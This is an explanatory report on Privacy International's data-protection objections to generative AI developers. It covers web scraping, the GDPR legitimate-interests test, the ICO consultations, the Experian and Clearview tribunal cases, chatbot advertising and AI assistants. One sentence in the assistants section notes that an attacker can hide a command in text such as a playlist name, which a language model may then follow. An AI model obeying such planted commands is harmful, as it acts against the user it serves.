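# Privacy International's challenges to generative AI developers' use of personal data

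## What does Privacy International object to, and which law does it invoke?

Privacy International (PI) is a London charity that researches and campaigns against abuses of data and technology by governments and companies. Since 2024 it has argued that the developers of the main generative AI models, which produce text, images or sound on request, built them on personal data taken from the web without an adequate legal basis. It also argues that those developers cannot honour people's rights over that data. It invokes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, the version the UK kept after Brexit. Most of PI's writing on the subject concerns large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers train LLMs on large amounts of text to predict and generate text.

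In evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, Privacy International (2025) said it was founded in 1990 and described its work as research, litigation and advocacy. It told the committee that AI tools might bring society considerable gains, and asked Parliament to hold them to the same legal standards as any other technology. In that sense, its dispute with generative AI is about compliance with existing rules.

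PI's first interventions were responses to a consultation by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO wanted to settle uncertainties about how UK data protection law applies to generative AI, according to SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024), so it published provisional positions and invited comment. The first of five chapters, on the legal basis for scraping the web, was open for comment from 15 January to 1 March 2024, LexBlog reported. The other four covered the purposes for which developers use data, the accuracy of a model's inputs and outputs, individual rights, and how responsibility is divided between the companies that build a model and those that use it. The ICO received 192 responses from organisations and 22 from members of the public, and published its conclusions in December 2024. PI responded to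 the first chapter in March and to the one on individual rights in June.

### How personal data reaches a model

Web scraping is the use of automated software to visit web pages, copy their contents and store the copies. The ICO's *Generative AI first call for evidence* places it in the first stage of development, when developers collect and clean data. They then train a base model on the data, fine-tune the model for a particular use, deploy it, and use feedback to improve it. The scraped pages include blogs, social media, forum discussions, product reviews and personal websites. The personal details on them come either from the person concerned or from somebody else, for instance in a forum thread or a leak. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds that scrapers have collected material that search engines used to rank too low for most people to find,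 as well as the contents of data breaches.

A developer can use data that another organisation has scraped. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection*, an explainer from about mid-2024, names two public datasets that developers have used: Common Crawl, a very large archive of copied web pages, and The Pile, a text collection that included a set of copyrighted books. The ICO expects a developer who uses another organisation's scraped data to comply with data protection law, just as one who scrapes directly must.

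Developers license some of the text they use. OpenAI, for example, has a licensing deal with the forum site Reddit. According to King and colleagues, developers turned to licensing after they had scraped about as much English text from the web as they could. The platform receives the money, however, and its licence does not by itself settle any issue between the developer and the people who wrote the posts.

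Finally, users may type personal data into their prompts, such as a medical history or a colleague's salary. The developer can keep those prompts and train later models on them.

People outside the companies don't know how much personal data has gone into each model by these routes. Privacy International acknowledges this but calls the presence of personal data in the training sets "a pretty safe bet". The evidence is stronger than that phrase suggests, because King and colleagues found that most of the large developers say their training data probably contains some.

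### What the law asks of a developer

The GDPR protects personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. It makes no general exception for information that is already public, so a name and an opinion in an open forum remain personal data after a scraper has copied them. By contrast, King and colleagues, drawing on legal work by Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig, point out that California's privacy act excludes most publicly available information, including social media profiles. This difference matters somewhat in practice because most of the developers PI criticises are American.

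The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Processing covers collection, storage and almost any other use. The ICO treats developers as controllers when they train their models. To process data lawfully, a controller must have a lawful basis under Article 6 and must not break other laws, such as copyright or contract law, while doing so.

Article 6 offers six lawful bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests. The ICO considers the first five "unlikely to be available" for training on scraped data, given current practices. It did not spell out its reasons, but they are easy to infer. A company that copies millions of pages has no contact with the people on them, so it cannot ask for their consent and has no contract with them. No statute obliges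 it to build a chatbot, nobody's life depends on the scraping, and a private company does not usually perform a public task. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the last point in *Comments to the ICO on Training Generative AI Models* (Bhatti, 2024), asking the regulator to widen the available bases to cover scraping for the public sector. That could help a government body with its own model, but it would do little for a commercial developer.

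Legitimate interests requires no consent, which makes it the natural choice for anyone who handles data about strangers. In return the controller has to pass a three-part test:

1. Its purpose must be legitimate.
2. The processing must be necessary for that purpose.
3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned must not override the interest that the controller pursues.

A shop that films its entrance to deter theft will often pass all three parts of the test, but one that films its changing rooms for the same reason fails the third. Scraping also has difficulty with the third part. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" because people do not know that a developer has their data, and so do not know to complain. PI believes that indiscriminate scraping for LLMs cannot pass the test, while the ICO holds that it can if the developer produces the evidence.

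A controller with a lawful basis must also follow other principles. Purpose limitation requires it to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits it to the data it needs for those purposes. The accuracy principle requires it to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date. To use special category data, which includes sensitive information on health, religion or sexuality, the controller must meet an additional condition under Article 9.

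People also have rights they can assert directly. The controller must tell them that it is using their data and why (the right to be informed). They can ask for a copy of the data (access), correction of errors (rectification) and deletion (erasure). They can also object to the use altogether, and a controller that relies on legitimate interests must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. Erasure and objection both have exceptions. PI argued in its June 2024 submission that the major models cannot accommodate these rights at all.

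### Where PI thinks language models depart from it

PI calls the prevailing way of building LLMs "data maximisation" and contrasts it with the principle of minimisation. In its explainer, PI says that developers could make AI tools with smaller datasets but that the norm is to use large ones. This description is hard to dispute, but it is incomplete as a legal argument because minimisation sets no fixed limit. Whether a trillion words is too many depends on what the developer needs them for, and a developer can reply that building a capable general model requires nearly all the data it can get. At the start of its consultation, the ICO was inclined to agree. It saw little evidence that anyone could develop generative AI from smaller, proprietary databases, though it later became more demanding on this point.

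PI's complaint about purpose carries more weight than its complaint about quantity, which partly depends on it. An LLM is meant to help with recipes, software and medical questions. PI argues that its developer cannot say exactly what it is collecting the data for, so people cannot know what will happen to their data. Nobody can work out how much data is necessary either, since that depends on the purpose. PI cites the data protection scholar Douwe Korff, who has criticised a "two-phase process" in which a company first trains a general model and only afterwards chooses a specific use, such as summarising legal documents.

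The ICO shares some of this worry. It asks developers to state their interest in specific terms, and to explain how they can ensure that a model's uses respect people's rights if they cannot foresee those uses. But it accepts that a business interest in developing a model and deploying it for gain may count as legitimate. The disagreement is over whether a purpose such as "We are building a language model in order to sell it" is specific enough to use as a standard.

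PI gives less support for its objection on accuracy. It asserts that developers who put quantity before quality endanger the accuracy principle, but offers no example or figure.

Privacy International also objects that a model can infer facts about a person that the person never disclosed. It cites a demonstration tool by researchers at SRI Lab that shows how easily LLMs do this. Combining large datasets may also reveal more than any one of them would alone. In its evidence to Parliament, Privacy International said that AI systems can predict race, ethnicity or political beliefs from data that is not sensitive in itself, which blurs the distinction between ordinary and sensitive data on which the law relies. A developer might remove every medical record from its training set and still produce a model that guesses people's illnesses from their shopping habits.

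The explainer also discusses prompts. People may not realise that a developer can use their questions for training, and OpenAI let them opt out only after the Italian data protection authority intervened. King and colleagues later examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025, together with the subsidiary documents linked from them (OpenAI alone relied on at least six). All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats. The researchers could not observe the training itself and took Californian law as their main yardstick, so the findings do not establish a breach of the GDPR. But they support PI's account, showing that the practice it described in 2024 was general among the largest American developers a year later. PI demands that training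 on chats be opt-in for everyone. In its 2025 analysis, *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, PI observed that ChatGPT's setting for this was off by default for customers such as enterprises but on for ordinary users.

### A prediction about advertising

Privacy International's mid-2024 essay *Generative AI won't take over the world, surveillance capitalism already has* argues that companies want so much data for commercial reasons. "Surveillance capitalism" commonly refers to the business of tracking people online, compiling profiles of them and selling advertisers the chance to reach them. PI reasoned that chatbots were decently useful but very expensive to run. It doubted that subscriptions would cover the cost, given their poor record in online news, and thought that companies like Google and Meta could not fall back on selling only to businesses. It concluded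 that they would turn to ads.

It was right about that. The AI search company Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024, and Microsoft added them to its Copilot assistant a few months later, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* The same article notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, followed with ads in August 2025, according to BMJ's *Advertising to the distressed*. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial in the United States on 9 February 2026 and, in an update, the UK launch on 11 August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers by 21 October. Google extended the ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries that month,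 according to Sood's *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (2026).

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $3 billion a year, at an annualized rate, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure is extrapolated from the Cyber Monday shopping peak. The rate before the holidays was $2 billion.

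PI's pessimism about subscriptions has proved less accurate. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising as one pillar of the business alongside subscriptions, enterprise products and usage fees, and the company shows ads only to users of its free plan and its cheap Go plan. The Star's *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, mocked the idea of chatbot ads in a Super Bowl commercial in which a chatbot promotes a dating site while giving advice.

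It is harder to judge the forecast that these ads would amount to surveillance. OpenAI says that advertisers never see a user's chats and receive only aggregate figures, that it keeps ads away from topics such as health and politics, and that users can switch personalisation off. Yet in the US trial, OpenAI chose ads using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. By the time it brought the system to 31 European countries in August, it had added tools familiar from social media advertising, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). They include custom audiences, which let a business target a chosen group, and a "pixel", code on the advertiser's site that helps to measure what people do after seeing an ad. OpenAI's assurances mostly concern what advertisers learn, but PI was at least as concerned about what the platform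 itself knows and how it uses that information. In that respect, the essay seems to describe fairly where ChatGPT was heading.

### AI assistants and the data on a person's own devices

In 2025 PI turned to AI assistants, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (April 2025) gives the example of asking an assistant to book a table at a tapas restaurant and invite the book club. To do this, the assistant needs access to the user's calendar, contacts, messages and perhaps location. An ordinary app asks for one or two of these for a defined reason, but an assistant becomes more useful with each additional source. Its developer also has an incentive to ask for permission as rarely as possible.

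PI foresees three consequences for privacy. First, the assistant creates a new body of data that reveals more than the separate sources do. A music service may know that someone plays a list of depressing songs, while an assistant can compare the list with that person's latest text messages and infer the cause. Second, any abuse by the developer would therefore do more harm than the same abuse by a single app. Third, the data may leave the device for the company's servers, because phones often lack the computing power to process it. Amazon had by then removed the option that stopped Echo speakers from sending it recordings.

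LLMs also have a security problem. They take instructions from the text they read, so an attacker can hide a command in something as harmless as a playlist name.

PI proposes narrow, temporary permissions, processing on the device wherever possible, and logs that users and outsiders can inspect. It cites the example of Recall, a Windows feature Microsoft announced in May 2024 that takes screenshots every few seconds to make past activity searchable. Security researchers found that the early version did not redact sensitive data and kept messages that users had deleted. After a public outcry, Microsoft made the feature opt-in and encrypted the stored images, which suggests that public pressure can change a product before any regulator rules on it.

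An AI assistant is in a different legal position from a scraper because the user has chosen it and the developer can ask that user for consent. Other people whose data is on the user's phone have not chosen it. A companion article, Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?*, mentions briefly that the data sent to company servers includes data about these people. PI could have made more of this, since they are in much the same position as people whose forum posts are scraped, with a company processing their data without their knowledge.

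The same article asks developers what prevents an assistant from making a payment without clear approval. Privacy International noted that OpenAI's agent asks for confirmation before consequential actions, but objected that the company leaves users to weigh the risks of what they share. In November 2026, Google brought to UK phones a test version of the feature that lets its Gemini assistant operate food and ride apps. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*, the assistant works inside a virtual phone and leaves the user to confirm the order. A confirmation step guards against unwanted purchases, but it doesn't limit how long the company keeps the data or what else it uses the data for.

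### The form of the challenge

PI had written about AI before ChatGPT existed, notably in a report with the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 in April 2018. Its main documents on generative AI and assistants are these:

- March 2024: submission to the ICO on the lawful basis for web scraping
- June 2024: submission to the ICO on individual rights
- About mid-2024: the explainer on LLMs and the essay on surveillance capitalism
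- November 2024: submission to the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities
- April 2025: the long read on AI assistants
- Later in 2025: the questions to the AI industry and the analysis of OpenAI's agent
- August 2025, revised in November: evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights

PI addresses these arguments to regulators, legislators and the public, and companies are not obliged to respond to them. PI does litigate in other fields. Its evidence to Parliament refers to its legal challenge in Europe against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that built its database from images scraped off the web. It cites actions by others against generative AI developers, such as the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and the Italian authority's intervention, but mentions no complaint or lawsuit of its own against them.

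## Can legitimate interests justify training on scraped personal data?

If PI is right that developers fail the three-part test, most of them have no lawful basis, because the ICO has ruled out the other five. *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, the ICO's December 2024 response to the first chapter of the consultation, gives its reasons. Consent fails partly because people must be able to withdraw it, and removing one person's data from a trained model may mean retraining the model at great expense. The ICO also thought the public task basis was highly unlikely to cover public-sector developers, and so in effect rejected the Center for Data Innovation's request to widen it.

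Seventy-seven organisations and 16 members of the public responded to this chapter. Of the 31 who used the ICO's survey form, 19 (61%) agreed with its initial analysis. Those 19 were a fifth of all respondents, and the ICO did not say how many of those who replied by email agreed. The largest group of responses, 18, came from the creative industries.

### The purpose test

PI argues in its March 2024 submission that general-purpose models have no specific purpose, and that releasing a model to third parties makes the problem worse.

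The ICO had identified third-party use as a difficulty in January. It expected a developer that runs a model on its own platform to have complete control over how people use it. A developer that offers the model through an API, an interface that lets other companies send it queries without holding a copy, can still block some queries, monitor use and bind its customers by contract. But a developer that hands over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may never learn what others do with it. The ICO warned that such a developer could find it extremely difficult to say precisely how its model benefits society. It wanted contractual controls and evidence that customers obey them, but it did not conclude that open models fail the test.

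The Center for Data Innovation's *Written Evidence Submission on the Lawful Basis for Web Scraping* (2024) disagreed with PI, arguing that building a model is a sufficient purpose. The think tank compared developers to search engines, which scrape the web without knowing what anyone will search for. The ICO does not stop search engines from doing this, so the think tank argued that it should not stop developers either.

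The comparison with search engines does show that a purpose can be specific even when nobody can foresee every use. A search engine copies pages so that people can find them, and that description is enough to work out which data it needs. "Building a model" names a product without saying what it does. A developer could make the purpose much more specific by listing the model's functions, such as answering questions in English or summarising documents. That would be narrower than the think tank wants and probably still too broad for PI.

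In December the ICO kept its requirement that developers identify a specific and clear interest, even for models with many uses. Some respondents had argued that all generative AI is innovative and that all innovation benefits society. The ICO answered that developers must show the benefits, and cited harmful deepfakes as an example of innovation that has none. But it also said that organisations can rely on interests that are "generic, trivial or controversial", although doing so weakens their position in the balancing test. A vague purpose therefore weakens a developer's case for relying on legitimate interests, whereas PI would have it rule out that legal basis.

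That reading is defensible, since few commercial purposes are illegitimate in themselves. But it leaves PI's objection to be answered in the next part of the test, because the ICO itself says a purpose must be clear enough for someone to assess what data is necessary to achieve it.

### The necessity test

The Center for Data Innovation supported the ICO's initial view that developers needed large-scale scraping, and saw no practical alternative. It argued that synthetic (model-generated) training data would not remove the need, because the model that generates it must first be trained on real data. Technology companies told the ICO that large, varied datasets also improve models' performance and help to avoid bias and inaccuracy.

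The think tank added that scraping public pages has little additional effect on people's rights, and pointed to voluntary protections. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through the Robots Exclusion Protocol, a file of instructions for automated visitors, and nearly 20% of the 1,000 most popular sites were by then blocking crawlers that gather data for AI. However, this is poor evidence that personal data is protected, because site owners decide whether to block crawlers, and the people who wrote the posts or are described in them usually have no say.

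The creative industries, more than PI, changed the ICO's mind. They argued that scraping could not be necessary because developers could license datasets from publishers. The ICO received evidence that some publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it transparently. In December it concluded that necessity was "not a settled issue". It encouraged developers to look for other sources and now expects any that scrape to explain why those sources would be unsuitable. It also promised further talks with companies, researchers and campaigners. But it did not say how broadly a developer may define its aim, which largely decides how much data counts as necessary. In a May 2026 blog post, the law firm EM Law (2026) found that the ICO's position had seemingly not changed since December.

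This was a gain for critics of scraping, but the benefit may go mostly to whoever licenses the text, as with Reddit's deal with OpenAI. When a newspaper licenses its archive, the defendants and witnesses in its court reports are no better informed than if a crawler had copied the same pages.

### The balancing test

The ICO considers training on scraped data a combination of two high-risk activities, invisible processing and the use of innovative technology, so a developer must carry out a formal risk assessment. The ICO distinguished possible harms from collecting the data, such as people losing control over it, from those caused by using the model, which may produce false statements about a person or help a criminal write a convincing phishing email.

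PI thinks the interests of the people whose data is scraped outweigh those of developers. Crawlers collect data indiscriminately, so they pick up sensitive data. PI also argues that people who put something online before 2022 could not reasonably have expected it to end up in a generative model.

Expectations matter because Recital 47, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, refers to what a person can reasonably expect "at the time and in the context of the collection" (quoted in Glenster, 2024, *The Lawful Basis for Web Scraping to Train Generative AI Models*, a submission from the University of Cambridge). This wording is a problem for PI because a developer collects a post when it scrapes the page, which may be many years after someone wrote it, and by 2026 most internet users have presumably heard that chatbots learn from the web. PI's argument is therefore strongest against models trained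 on material scraped before the end of 2022. For later scraping, PI needs a court to ask what people expected when they posted. The ICO came close to that approach when it explained why consent is unavailable, saying that people who first provided their data could not have anticipated this use of it by another organisation.

The Center for Data Innovation thinks that anyone who puts information on the open internet should expect some processing. It argues that the data's availability should automatically satisfy the balancing test unless someone has said otherwise, for instance by blocking crawlers. If somebody else leaked or posted the data, the Center would blame whoever did so, since later users cannot trace its origin. But the GDPR protects public information too, and this approach would leave very little of the balancing test because availability would decide the outcome by default.

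Both sides compare generative AI with search engines. The think tank says search engines also process data invisibly, and that people expect this because they can find their own data by searching. That explanation helps show why PI contrasts the two technologies. A person can search for their name, see the page and ask its owner to take it down. Since the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Google in 2014, people in Europe have also been able to ask search engines to remove certain links. A language model offers no list of the pages that mention someone. In the developers' favour, a search engine will show an embarrassing page to anyone who looks for it, while a model trained on trillions of words will seldom reproduce any one post. PI's contrast is therefore strong on people's control over their data but much weaker on exposure, although the ICO notes that models can leak personal information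 in certain contexts.

The ICO's answer in December was conditional. It said developers are "likely to struggle to pass the balancing test" if poor transparency leaves people unable to exercise their rights. It also wanted developers to consider financial losses, such as when a digital copy of a fashion model replaces them in a show. Companies had suggested that licence terms could protect people when a developer releases an open model. The ICO would give weight to such terms only if they include data protection requirements and the developer makes sure that users meet them. It had not received enough verifiable evidence to judge whether technical safeguards work.

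The same document says that many developers were not meeting their basic duty to tell people about the scraping. Together, these statements come close to PI's judgment of the industry in 2024. The ICO disagrees with PI about whether a more careful developer could do better.

### A forum post from 2012

Suppose a man wrote under his full name on an open patients' forum in 2012 that he had Crohn's disease and that a particular drug had helped him. In 2021 a developer scraped the forum and millions of other sites, and trained a general chatbot on the data.

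The developer would probably satisfy the ICO's purpose test by saying that it meant to sell an assistant that answers everyday questions, including questions about health. PI would reply that this purpose is so broad that it could describe almost anything.

Whether data is necessary for training depends on how much of it is assessed at once. No single post is necessary to a model of this size, but a developer that excluded every post for that reason would have nothing left to train on. The ICO asks developers to justify each type of data they collect, which is a sensible middle course. The type here is accounts of illness by named people. The accounts may well be useful because they show how patients describe their symptoms, but the names add little. The developer would have to explain why it did not remove the names, leave out patients' forums or obtain such accounts in another way.

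The developer can argue that its product is useful and that the chatbot is unlikely ever to repeat this man's story, while he can argue that the information is sensitive and that he did not know what happened to it. In 2012 he may have expected other patients to read the post, and perhaps an employer to find it through a search engine, but hardly a company to build software from it. He seems to have the better case if the developer kept his name and told nobody. The developer's case becomes much stronger if it removed his name and any other identifying details before training.

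Suppose a man writes about his illness in a signed post on an open forum. Health information is special category data, so legitimate interests alone cannot justify using it. Glenster argues that a developer would need his explicit consent and that an indiscriminate crawler is unlikely to tell sensitive data from ordinary data. The consent claim goes too far, because Article 9 also permits the use of data that a person has "manifestly made public", and his post arguably qualifies. If his sister had written the post, a crawler would copy it in the same way, but he would have made nothing public, and it is hard to see which other condition the developer could use.

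Civil society groups told the ICO that they could not see how developers would ever meet an Article 9 condition. The ICO replied that it was scrutinising the issue, and that a developer's lack of intent to process sensitive data generally does not affect whether Article 9 applies. PI might have done better to put this argument first, since developers cannot rebut it by showing a legitimate commercial purpose.

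### What remains of the Experian precedent

PI's submission cites the ICO's actions against Experian and Clearview AI. By March 2024 the ICO had lost most of the Experian case and all of the Clearview case before the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions.

The marketing arm of Experian, a credit reference agency, held profiles of about 51 million people, effectively every adult in the UK, with up to 370 predicted characteristics each. It took the underlying data from public registers, Experian's credit business and other companies. In October 2020 the ICO ordered Experian to notify people directly and to stop any processing that the balance of interests did not favour. The First-tier Tribunal replaced this with a much narrower order in February 2023. The Upper Tribunal, in *Information Commissioner v Experian Limited* (2024), dismissed the ICO's appeal a month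 after PI made its submission.

The ICO lost largely on the facts. The First-tier Tribunal found that the worst likely result for anyone was a marketing leaflet, and that Experian's privacy information was clear enough for people who wanted to read it. It considered predicted characteristics less intrusive than real ones, which does not help PI's complaint about inference. An ICO witness accepted that parts of his statement were "completely wrong, completely misleading and perverse". When the ICO argued on appeal that Experian should redo its legitimate interests assessments, the Upper Tribunal replied that this demand assumed the processing was intrusive, opaque and harmful, all of which the First-tier Tribunal had rejected. The case therefore does not support the idea that processing fails the balancing test merely because it is done on a huge scale, and anyone who alleges harm from such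 processing will need evidence.

Three other findings are more useful to PI:

- Experian had taken data on some 5.3 million people from public sources, mainly the open electoral register, without sending them a privacy notice. The tribunal refused to excuse this on grounds of cost and held that the processing had not been transparent, fair or lawful. That conclusion was not in dispute on appeal.
- Experian had used some of this data to build models. The tribunal said that any processing of data collected without a required notice would remain non-compliant, even if inclusion in a model had made the data anonymous. It ordered no remedy for the models because it could not order steps that were unclear or impossible to carry out.
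- Experian had once used data that other companies had collected with people's consent. The tribunal did not accept legitimate interests as a proper basis for that use, though Experian had since stopped.

A developer that trains an LLM on forum posts without telling the people who wrote them is in a similar position to Experian with its models. The developer can more plausibly plead disproportionate effort, because Experian held names and addresses, while scraped posts often include no contact details. But the man with Crohn's disease could cite the tribunal's remark that sharing intimate health details calls for more transparency than using data about somebody's preferred supermarket.

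### What remains of the Clearview precedent

Clearview looks like a closer parallel because it scraped the open web. The ICO fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal overturned both, holding that the GDPR did not apply because Clearview served only law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and EU, and their contractors, as DLA Piper explains in *ICO v Clearview* (2025). The tribunal never considered whether the scraping would otherwise have breached the regulation, according to Clifford Chance's *First-tier Tribunal dismisses UK ICO's Clearview enforcement and monetary penalty notices* (2023).

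The ICO won its appeal to the Upper Tribunal in October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a case in which PI intervened. The tribunal rejected Clearview's claim that work for foreign governments took it outside the GDPR. It also interpreted the monitoring of behaviour broadly, which matters because monitoring is one of the activities that bring a foreign company under the regulation. Monitoring can include automated collection and storage of data with a view to profiling people later, even if another company does the profiling. The tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

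Before that could happen, Clearview obtained permission to go to the Court of Appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The regulator is now named in the case as the Information Commission (Crane, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, 2026). PI intervened again with an 18-page argument that a private company cannot shelter behind its state clients (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). Clearview replied that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). The court had not given judgment by early December.

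Even if the regulator wins completely, the case will establish only that the GDPR applies to Clearview. The UK tribunals have not yet decided whether Clearview's scraping was lawful, so the case is not yet authority on legitimate interests. The ruling on jurisdiction is also of limited use against the large chatbot developers, because the GDPR applies on a separate ground to companies that offer their products to people in the UK. The ruling might matter for a developer that trains abroad and sells nothing in Britain, but that developer could argue that it collects text to build a model and has no plan to profile anyone.

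The facts also differ, because Clearview exists to identify a particular person from a photograph, while a chatbot developer mostly has no interest in who wrote a given sentence. SCL's *First-Tier Tribunal overturns fine of £7.5 million by ICO on Clearview AI* records that the ICO found, among other things, that Clearview had failed to meet the higher standard for biometric data. Both businesses scrape data from people who don't know it is being collected, which makes the comparison fair in argument, but the Clearview case falls well short of a precedent for chatbot developers.

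### Would acceptance open the door to other scrapers?

PI also warns that if regulators accept legitimate interests as a legal basis for generative AI, they will end up allowing other kinds of mass scraping. Other companies will certainly make the same argument. But the law requires each controller to pass the test for its own purpose, so a chatbot developer's success would not show that a face-search company's interests outweigh those of the people in its database.

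How far the warning is justified depends on the reasons a regulator gives. The ICO did not adopt the Center for Data Innovation's view that public availability automatically satisfies the balancing test, which would have helped Clearview as much as OpenAI, because the photographs Clearview copied were public. But the ICO's January reasoning on necessity carried a similar risk. It treated a product's need for enormous amounts of data as a reason to find the scraping necessary, which favours the companies that want the most data. The December demand that developers consider other sources corrects this for text, where publishers have something to license. It would do less to restrain a company that wants to identify any face in the world, since such a company can plausibly say that no licensed collection would be large enough, which would leave only the balancing test to stop it.

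## Can people exercise their data rights against a trained model?

The ICO says that developers will struggle with the balancing test if people cannot exercise their rights, so those rights also affect whether the training was lawful. In its June 2024 submission, PI said that the major models cannot accommodate them. In its summary, *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*, PI adds that innovation does not excuse this failure.

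PI was responding to the ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* (2024). The ICO gave its final position that December in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. Only six respondents used the survey form for this chapter, and three agreed with the ICO's initial analysis. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, argued for more flexibility in its *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2024).

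The man whose signed 2012 forum post about his Crohn's disease a developer scraped in 2021 is a useful test of all three positions.

### The right to be informed

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that did not collect people's data from them directly must tell them where it came from, among other things. PI says that developers' notices are too vague to comply. The ICO largely agrees, saying that a phrase like "publicly accessible information" is unlikely to help people work out whether a developer has their data. CIPL thinks a general public notice should be enough, because developers cannot review every item in such large datasets or index them by person. But a developer does not need to index data by person to find out which sites its crawler visited. The man would learn most of what he needs to know from a notice that named the patients' forum.

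PI also argues that commercial developers must notify people individually because they cannot use the exemption for "disproportionate effort" in Article 14(5)(b). That provision excuses a controller when notification is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, "in particular" for archiving, research or statistics. PI reads these as the only purposes covered, but "in particular" normally introduces examples.

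The authorities are against PI on this point. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft from July 2026, says the phrase leaves room for cases outside the listed fields, although controllers in those cases should not rely on the exemption routinely. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had already accepted that scrapers might use the exemption if they met its conditions, according to William Fry's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB Regulatory Insights from Taskforce Report*. The First-tier Tribunal rejected Experian's claim of disproportionate effort because, according to the law firm Wiggin, the company should have met the expense over time as part of routine compliance. The tribunal would not have needed that reasoning if the exemption were closed to businesses.

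In the UK, Parliament has since removed the wording PI relied on. On 5 February 2026, section 77 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 14(5)(b) with an exemption that does not mention research or archiving. Whether the effort is disproportionate now depends on factors including the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards applied. A controller that uses the exemption must still publish the information.

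CIPL has a good practical argument against individual notices. To write to the man, the developer would have to work out which of several people with his name he is and then find his address, which means processing more of his data. The EDPB gives two examples, and his case falls between them. In the first, a developer collects forum posts going back 20 years that contain no direct identifiers. It doesn't have to notify people individually if it publishes the information a notice would contain and takes precautions, such as leaving out pages that directly identify people. In the second, a developer scrapes recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their names and email addresses, and must notify them all. The man's post is old and has no email address, but it includes his name. By the EDPB's reasoning, the developer might not have to write to him, but it should probably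 have left out his page, which would have protected him better than a letter.

### A public registry

PI proposed a public registry of models, citing California's register of data brokers, the companies that trade in personal data. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) mentions that one unnamed civil society organisation had suggested an AI registry, but it does not commit the ICO to creating one.

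California's experience suggests that a register of data brokers does little by itself. About a quarter of the roughly 570 registered brokers disclosed that they had received no deletion requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. In January 2026 the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, added a platform that sends one person's request to more than 600 brokers. Since 1 August, brokers have had to download the requests and delete any matching data within 45 days, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). More than 500,000 Californians had registered by late August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). A law called SB 361 also requires brokers to disclose whether they have sold personal data to AI developers or shared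 it with them in the past year, according to the law firm Finnegan.

This makes PI's proposal look better than it did in 2024, if the registry can also pass on requests. But a broker can match a request against the names, email addresses and phone numbers it holds. Scraped text often has none of these, and a trained model has no individual records. A registry could send the man's request to every developer at once, but each developer would still have to find a way to act on it.

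The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to list the top 10% of scraped domains by volume of content, with a lower threshold for small companies. This provides some of the transparency PI wants, but a small patients' forum could easily fall below the cut-off, and the summary doesn't give people a way to make a request. A searchable list of the pages scraped and the dates of collection would be more useful to the man, but the EDPB recommends this only as good practice.

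### The right of access

When people ask for a copy of their data, developers often reply that they cannot identify individuals in their training sets. PI answers that the developers' models produce information about named people.

The developers' argument rests on Article 11 of the GDPR. A controller that does not need to identify people for its own purposes need not gather extra information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, which include access, correction and erasure, do not apply unless that person supplies enough information to be identified. CIPL wants developers to be able to rely on this. Some trade bodies went further and told the ICO that data a developer cannot link to a person is not personal data.

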